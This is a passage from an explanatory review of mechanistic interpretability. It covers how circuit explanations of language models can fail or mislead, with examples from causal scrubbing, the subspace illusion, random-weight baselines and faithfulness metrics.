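For larger models, some of the evidence is only behavioural. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a formula for how accuracy falls as problems get longer. On addition, the formula fitted Google's Gemini Flash and a DeepSeek model but failed completely for Gemini Pro. When the prompt made Pro follow a set digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted Pro too. Pro probably uses different algorithms for numbers of different lengths under normal prompting. If so, a hypothesis that describes only one of them would leave a remainder because it covers too broad a task, even if each algorithm is clean.

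### One task, several circuits

Rai and colleagues tested whether a single task can need several circuits. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, varying the complexity, sentence structure or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They ran each circuit on the other variants of the same kind. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

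| Task | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The 86 one-way transfers may occur because one circuit contains the other, so they don't necessarily mean that the model uses separate mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for adding two numbers didn't work for three.

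Some of the differences were gradual. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task and only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. But circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped with Jaccard indices of 0.60–0.76, and the overlap fell steadily as positions got further apart, reaching 0.41 between the first and the eighth. The seven pairs that failed in both directions, all from IOI or the box task, are the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

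A broad task can also completely hide the fact that the model uses several mechanisms for it. The joint circuit for addition and the box task did at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition and 55% only in the one for boxes. Just 2% were in neither, so the search had merged the two circuits.

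Rai and colleagues therefore recommend grouping prompts before searching for circuits. They grouped prompts by which edges mattered most for each, without using information about which variant a prompt came from. This separated the variants well for the seven pairs, with all of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the box prompts landing in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. For the other pairs, the circuits from these groups were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

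### The same head with different inputs

A model can also use the same components in different ways on two prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate IOI circuit for every prompt. They started from the components that directly raise the correct name's logit. To find which signals from earlier components made each attention head attend to a particular token, they removed signals one by one, starting with the most influential, until the head stopped attending there. They then repeated this for the components that had sent those signals.

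In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence. In Pythia-160M, they formed more groups, which were smaller and depended on the prompt's wording. So the number of circuits a task needs can depend on the model.

One of the Name Mover Heads, head 9 in layer 9, was active in both of GPT-2 small's groups but received very different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9 responds to that mark. When the right name comes first, the mark can't identify it, so the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

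A hypothesis that lists only components would miss this difference, because the same head copies the right name in both cases. Causal scrubbing could detect it. To test the claim that the head always receives the same kind of signal, researchers would swap its inputs between the two name orders, which would probably raise the loss. Dividing the prompts by name order would remove that part of the remainder without changing the list of heads. Chen and colleagues had to make the same division in one of their searches for alternative IOI circuits.

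### Heuristics or a task that is too broad?

If a task is too broad, each prompt belongs to one group, and each group has its own procedure. With heuristics, each prompt uses several rules and shares each rule with different prompts, so the prompts don't divide into separate groups. In the worked example, 187 + 67 shares its range rule with 200 + 65 and its last-digit rule with 31 + 13, but 200 + 65 and 31 + 13 share no rule. With 30 range rules and 10 last-digit rules, a model could handle up to 300 combinations using 40 rules. Researchers who looked for one circuit per group would find hundreds of heavily overlapping circuits.

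Researchers can divide the prompts into a few groups, find a circuit for each, and measure the remainder on new prompts. They should compare the result with random groups of the same size, since a circuit may fit a smaller group better by chance. If the remainder almost disappears for the chosen groups but not for the random ones, the original task was too broad.

If the remainder persists in every group of prompts, researchers can restore the omitted components a few at a time. Restoring a missing step of an algorithm should reduce the remainder on nearly all prompts, or on those where the algorithm uses that step, such as sums that need a carry. Restoring a missing heuristic should reduce it only on the prompts that the heuristic's rule covers, and restoring another should reduce it on a different, partly overlapping set. A few groups or rules count as an explanation if together they also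 account for new prompts, but if their number keeps growing with the number of prompts, the researchers are only listing cases.

By this standard, the IOI remainder in GPT-2 small probably comes partly from treating two name orders as one task. Franco and colleagues explain where heads attend, not the logit difference, so their results don't show how large that part is. For addition, the missing neurons with long periods in Llama-3.1-8B seem to reflect an incomplete algorithm. The 25% of performance that Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula loses in GPT-J could come from an incomplete algorithm or from heuristics. The formula probably lacks a component if the failures cluster on sums with a common property, such as large numbers, but heuristics are the better explanation if the failures are scattered and each needs its own correction.

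## Can a wrong hypothesis leave almost no remainder?

A wrong hypothesis can leave no remainder. Its errors may cancel in the average, it may predict the right answers without describing how the model reaches them, or the test may be so flexible that almost any hypothesis can fit. Shlegeris came to regret that Redwood Research had presented causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. He prefers to describe it as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can compare with what the model does. If the prediction fails, something in the hypothesis is wrong, but a wrong hypothesis may still pass because different hypotheses can make the same prediction.

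### Errors that cancel

Researchers tested the reliability of causal scrubbing on small hand-built programs whose workings they knew. It did well on a program that adds four digits from left to right. They wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the program could add the digits. The true order had a squared error of 0, and shuffling the labels gave 68.2. Swapping the two digits that the program adds first correctly made no difference. Other changes raised the error, which was higher the more steps were wrong in a hypothesis.

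The same group also built cases in which the test fails. In one, a program is supposed to compute the XOR of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, but it always returns the first bit. The hypothesis claims that the program returns the second bit, so scrubbing keeps the second bit and replaces the first with a random one.

| Input | Right answer | Program's answer | Program's error | Average error after scrubbing |
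|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average error does not change, so the group reports a loss recovered of 100%, even though the hypothesis names the wrong bit. That percentage is a little artificial because the program does no better than chance. Shuffled labels would also give an error of 0.5, so the formula for loss recovered would divide zero by zero.

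The group's other example avoids this problem. A program adds up three digits and a last number that is either +1 or −1, then adds a further 2 by mistake, so its error is always 2. The hypothesis claims that the last number is irrelevant, so scrubbing replaces it at random:

| Last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 4 |
| Either | The same number | 50% | 2 |

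The average error is still 2. Shuffling the labels gives an average error of 6.0, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though it ignores one of the four inputs. The mistake would show up in the squared error, which rises from 4 to 6, but the loss recovered would still be about 96%.

This kind of cancellation can happen only when the model makes errors. If the program added the numbers correctly, there would be no errors for the swaps to remove, and they would raise its average error from 0 to 1. If its mistaken offset were 1 instead of 2, the average would rise from 1 to 1.5. Improvements on some inputs can't add up to more than the model's total loss, so they can't offset more damage than that on other inputs. Some cancellation is always possible in language models, because no model can predict text perfectly.

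### Right answers, unknown method

A hypothesis can also be true but less specific than researchers think. Suppose part of a model sorts a list, and researchers describe it as "this part sorts the list". Quicksort and mergesort are different algorithms that both fit this description, so the test can't distinguish them. Shlegeris pointed out that it could if the hypothesis listed quicksort's separate steps and matched each one to a component. The hypothesis would then fail the test on a model that used mergesort.

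The group demonstrated the problem with a program that takes two digits from 1 to 9, x₀ and x₁, and checks whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁. The hypothesis was that it checks whether x₀ is greater than x₁. The scrubbed loss was zero because the two checks always agree on positive numbers. They can disagree when a number is negative. For −1 and 2, the program returns yes, since −1 is less than ½, but the hypothesis predicts no. The zero loss would have misled researchers trying to predict the program's behavior on new kinds of input.

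### Average loss or matching outputs?

Causal scrubbing normally compares the model's average loss with the scrubbed model's. Critics of this choice proposed comparing the two models' outputs on each input, then averaging the differences. In the offset example, the outputs differ by 1 on average, so the false hypothesis would no longer look perfect.

One critic imagined a network that has learned to compute sin(x) and is tested on data where every label is 0. If the scrubbed network computes cos(x), both networks have a mean squared error of 0.5 over a full cycle. The scrubbed network therefore recovers all of the loss, even though its outputs are quite different from the original network's.

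Shlegeris defended the average loss, arguing that it is sometimes what researchers want to explain. They may want to know why a model does well on its test data to predict whether it will do well elsewhere. A measure that compares outputs, such as KL divergence, penalises an explanation for leaving out random interference between features, as in the toy model of superposition, even if the interference is irrelevant to that question. It also penalises leaving out a heuristic that changes some answers without affecting average performance.

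Another of the method's designers responded to the sine example by arguing that matching outputs would not be enough either. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), a hypothesis that includes only the first term matches every output but misses the other two parts of the network.

One compromise is to keep the loss but compare it input by input, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did when they averaged absolute differences. This exposes both of the group's examples, but it can still miss a change from one wrong answer to an equally wrong one, such as from 1 too high to 1 too low.

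The choice matters in real models. For example, the account of the copy-suppression head scored much higher on average loss than on absolute differences. Such a gap could come from noise that the account rightly leaves out or from real errors that cancel. One way to tell is to check whether the changes follow a pattern. In the offset example, scrubbing never increases the error when the last number is +1 and never decreases it when the last number is −1, a pattern that noise would not produce.

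### Choosing the most damaging swaps

Causal scrubbing picks swaps at random, but Shlegeris suggested looking for the allowed swaps that make the hypothesis look worst. In his version, an adversary rules out some of the swaps by adding claims to the hypothesis, then runs the usual test.

This catches the false hypothesis about XOR. The adversary adds the claim that the first bit matters whenever the second bit is 1. Scrubbing then leaves 01 and 11 unchanged, where the program is always wrong, and randomises the first bit only for 00 and 10, where the program would otherwise always be right. This raises the average error from 0.5 to 0.75.

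However, it doesn't catch the offset example. If the hypothesis lets +1 replace −1, it also lets −1 replace +1. The two swaps happen equally often, so the average error stays at 2 whatever the adversary adds. Another participant in the discussion described a stricter version, in which the adversary may use the single worst replacement every time. Using +1 for every input gives errors of 2 and 4, which average 3, and the hypothesis fails.

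The harsher test can reject a true hypothesis, because an adversary can also exploit harmless noise. This would happen if the model had some interference and the adversary always chose the most damaging interference. The group that built the examples also expected a worst-case score to be less useful for measuring how wrong a hypothesis is.

### Several explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted all the explanations that pass common tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR perfectly. They found 85 circuits in it that give the right answer on every input without the rest of the network. Each circuit had on average about 536 interpretations, or ways to label its neurons with logic gates that fit their activations.

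One neuron can have two labels, depending on the threshold above which it counts as "on". Suppose its activation is 0.1 on input 00, 0.5 on 01 and 10, and 0.9 on 11. With a threshold of 0.3 the neuron computes OR, and with a threshold of 0.7 it computes AND. One common formula for XOR, "A or B, but not both", uses both gates, so the choice of label changes which algorithm the network seems to run.

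Tests that swap activations did not show which of two XOR algorithms the network used. The researchers looked for neurons that might hold each algorithm's intermediate results. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network for which every swap had the predicted effect, including some for each algorithm.

The problem got worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. No network in these experiments had exactly one circuit interpretation.

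These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations differ. The researchers counted every circuit that worked, including any with unnecessary parts, so some of the 85 may differ only in neurons that do nothing useful. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, and a task with more inputs would rule out more labels. But the ambiguity remained in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. The two IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, which share few edges, are an example of what Chen and colleagues call strong circuit non-uniqueness.

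Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, so nobody needs to choose between them. Likewise, an explanation of a network could be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. This argument is weaker if the rival explanations agree only on the inputs researchers have tested, as in the example with negative numbers.

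### Explanations of random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any learned algorithm that a method finds in one is a false positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses did not correct for the large number of comparisons, so they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

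In one of the paper's experiments, researchers trained simple classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model. The classifiers beat random guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from classifiers trained on the activations of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Much of the information is already in the words, and some of it survives passing through random layers. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random copies.

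These classifiers only test what information a layer contains, but circuit researchers usually want to know what the model does with it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that tests based on swaps can also succeed on random networks. In these tests, researchers train a map that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two prompts, convert the result back into activations, and check whether the model gives the answer their hypothesis predicts. Most researchers allow only simple maps, such as rotations, but Sutter and colleagues also used neural networks.

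One hypothesis about indirect object identification (IOI) is that the model stores which of two orders the names come in. In tests that used a neural network to map the model's activations to this variable, every swap gave the predicted answer, even in Pythia models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter Pythia began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible map scored nearly 100% from the start. Maps limited to rotations came close to that score only in the fully trained model.

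The flexible map can succeed by solving the task itself. A random layer still carries nearly all the information about the prompt, so the map can learn to recognise the order of the names and then produce whatever activation makes the model output the desired name. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a map with a perfect score exists for any algorithm that solves the same task as the network. The proof requires maps of unlimited complexity, so it does not apply to rotations. But allowing only rotations assumes that models store variables in a simple linear form, and they see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

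### The subspace illusion

Even a very simple map can give a misleading result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied swaps along a single direction in a layer's activations. Their toy network takes a number x, sets three hidden units to (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals the input. The signal travels through h₃, while h₁ has no connection to the output and h₂ is always zero.

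Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and researchers want to insert information from the input 5, whose units are (5, 0, 5). They swap along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂, raising the sum h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5. This adds 2 to each unit and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if they had replaced h₃. This result could wrongly suggest that the network stores its input along the diagonal. The swap used variation in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to switch on h₂, which the network never otherwise uses. Replacing both units completely would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

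Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in layer 8's MLP that seemed to carry the order of the names in IOI prompts. Swapping activations along it reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on new names and sentence templates. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. When they swapped the MLP's whole activation, the logit difference rose by 8%. For a direction in the residual stream after the same layer, the corresponding three swaps reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%. A reduction above 100% means that the other name has the higher logit on average.

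In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed this way of finding directions, reject the word "illusion". They point out that removing the part of a direction that has no effect on the output can also make a genuine direction look false. In the toy network, h₃ carries the signal, but part of its direction has no effect on the output because a rise in h₃ can be offset by a fall in h₂. Removing that part and repeating the swap from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

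Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 small weak. The swap in the MLP changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. A large percentage change in the logit difference can mean little if the model was already almost undecided. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that shifts the difference by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

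Makelov and colleagues report a similar effect for factual recall, where they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained on a single pair will overfit and support only the hypothesis that the model returns the other fact's answer.

The objection about h₃ is sound, so the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% does not by itself prove that the direction is false. But the objection does not explain why swapping the MLP's whole activation failed to move the model towards the other name, which it should have done at least slightly if the MLP normally passed on the order of the names. Both sides agree that the residual stream is a much better place to look for this information than the MLP.

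### When the better circuit gets the worse score

A misleading score can also lead an automatic search to the wrong circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits, calling a circuit better if it gave the model's own answer on more new prompts. Among circuits from four automatic search methods, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness, measured by KL divergence, in 13.2–24.4% of pairs.

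They also made circuits without any search, by swapping parts of known circuits for other parts of the model. For Greater-Than, they judged each circuit by how often it gave an end year later than the start year, whether or not the model gave the same end year. The worse circuit scored as more faithful in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. In the zero-ablation pairs where this happened, the worse circuit gave a valid end year about 26 percentage points less often than the other circuit.

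Under resampling, the differences were usually only a few points, and with 100 test prompts some may be due to chance. But across the four tasks in pretrained models, 333 pairs differed by at least five points. Geng and colleagues attribute the differences to the unusual signals that a circuit receives during ablation, which affect some circuits more than others. When they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases, this corrected the ranking in 96. Their own measure of the better circuit also relies on resampling, so a circuit that scores higher on it is not necessarily the one the model uses.

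### Checks that catch a false hypothesis

When two explanations leave the same remainder, researchers can look for an intervention for which they predict different outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A, one with only B and one with both all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. But if researchers set A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B still predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both remains. Adding interventions can never make more explanations fit perfectly, though in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

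Researchers can also repeat their whole analysis, including the search, on copies of the model with random weights. If b of B random copies score at least as high as the real model, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random copies reaches the real model's score, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The test needs no further training of the original model. Randomising only one block of layers, or using a partly trained checkpoint, tests more specific alternatives.

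If the circuit produces the behaviour, ablating it should ruin the behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* includes this check because mean ablation alone might have made an explanation look better than it was. Backup pathways can make a correct circuit fail the check, so a failure needs further investigation.

The rest of the model should also score poorly without the circuit, though not always zero. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez found that both the complements of their circuits and random circuits had faithfulness scores of about 0.1–0.2, so a circuit that scores 0.2 on those questions explains almost nothing. For a circuit found on mixed data, such as the one for addition and the box task, researchers also need separate scores for each kind of prompt.

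Some failures depend on assumptions that the score does not test. *Position* (2026) identifies three such assumptions behind activation swaps: the named components include every pathway that matters, the swap does not activate a dormant pathway, and the score measures the property of interest. It recommends that researchers state such assumptions so that others can test them.

Testing many hypotheses on the same prompts also creates false positives. If each of 20 useless hypotheses has a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes error bounds that stay valid while researchers keep testing and revising hypotheses. A simpler precaution is to set some prompts aside at the start and use them only once, to test the final hypothesis.
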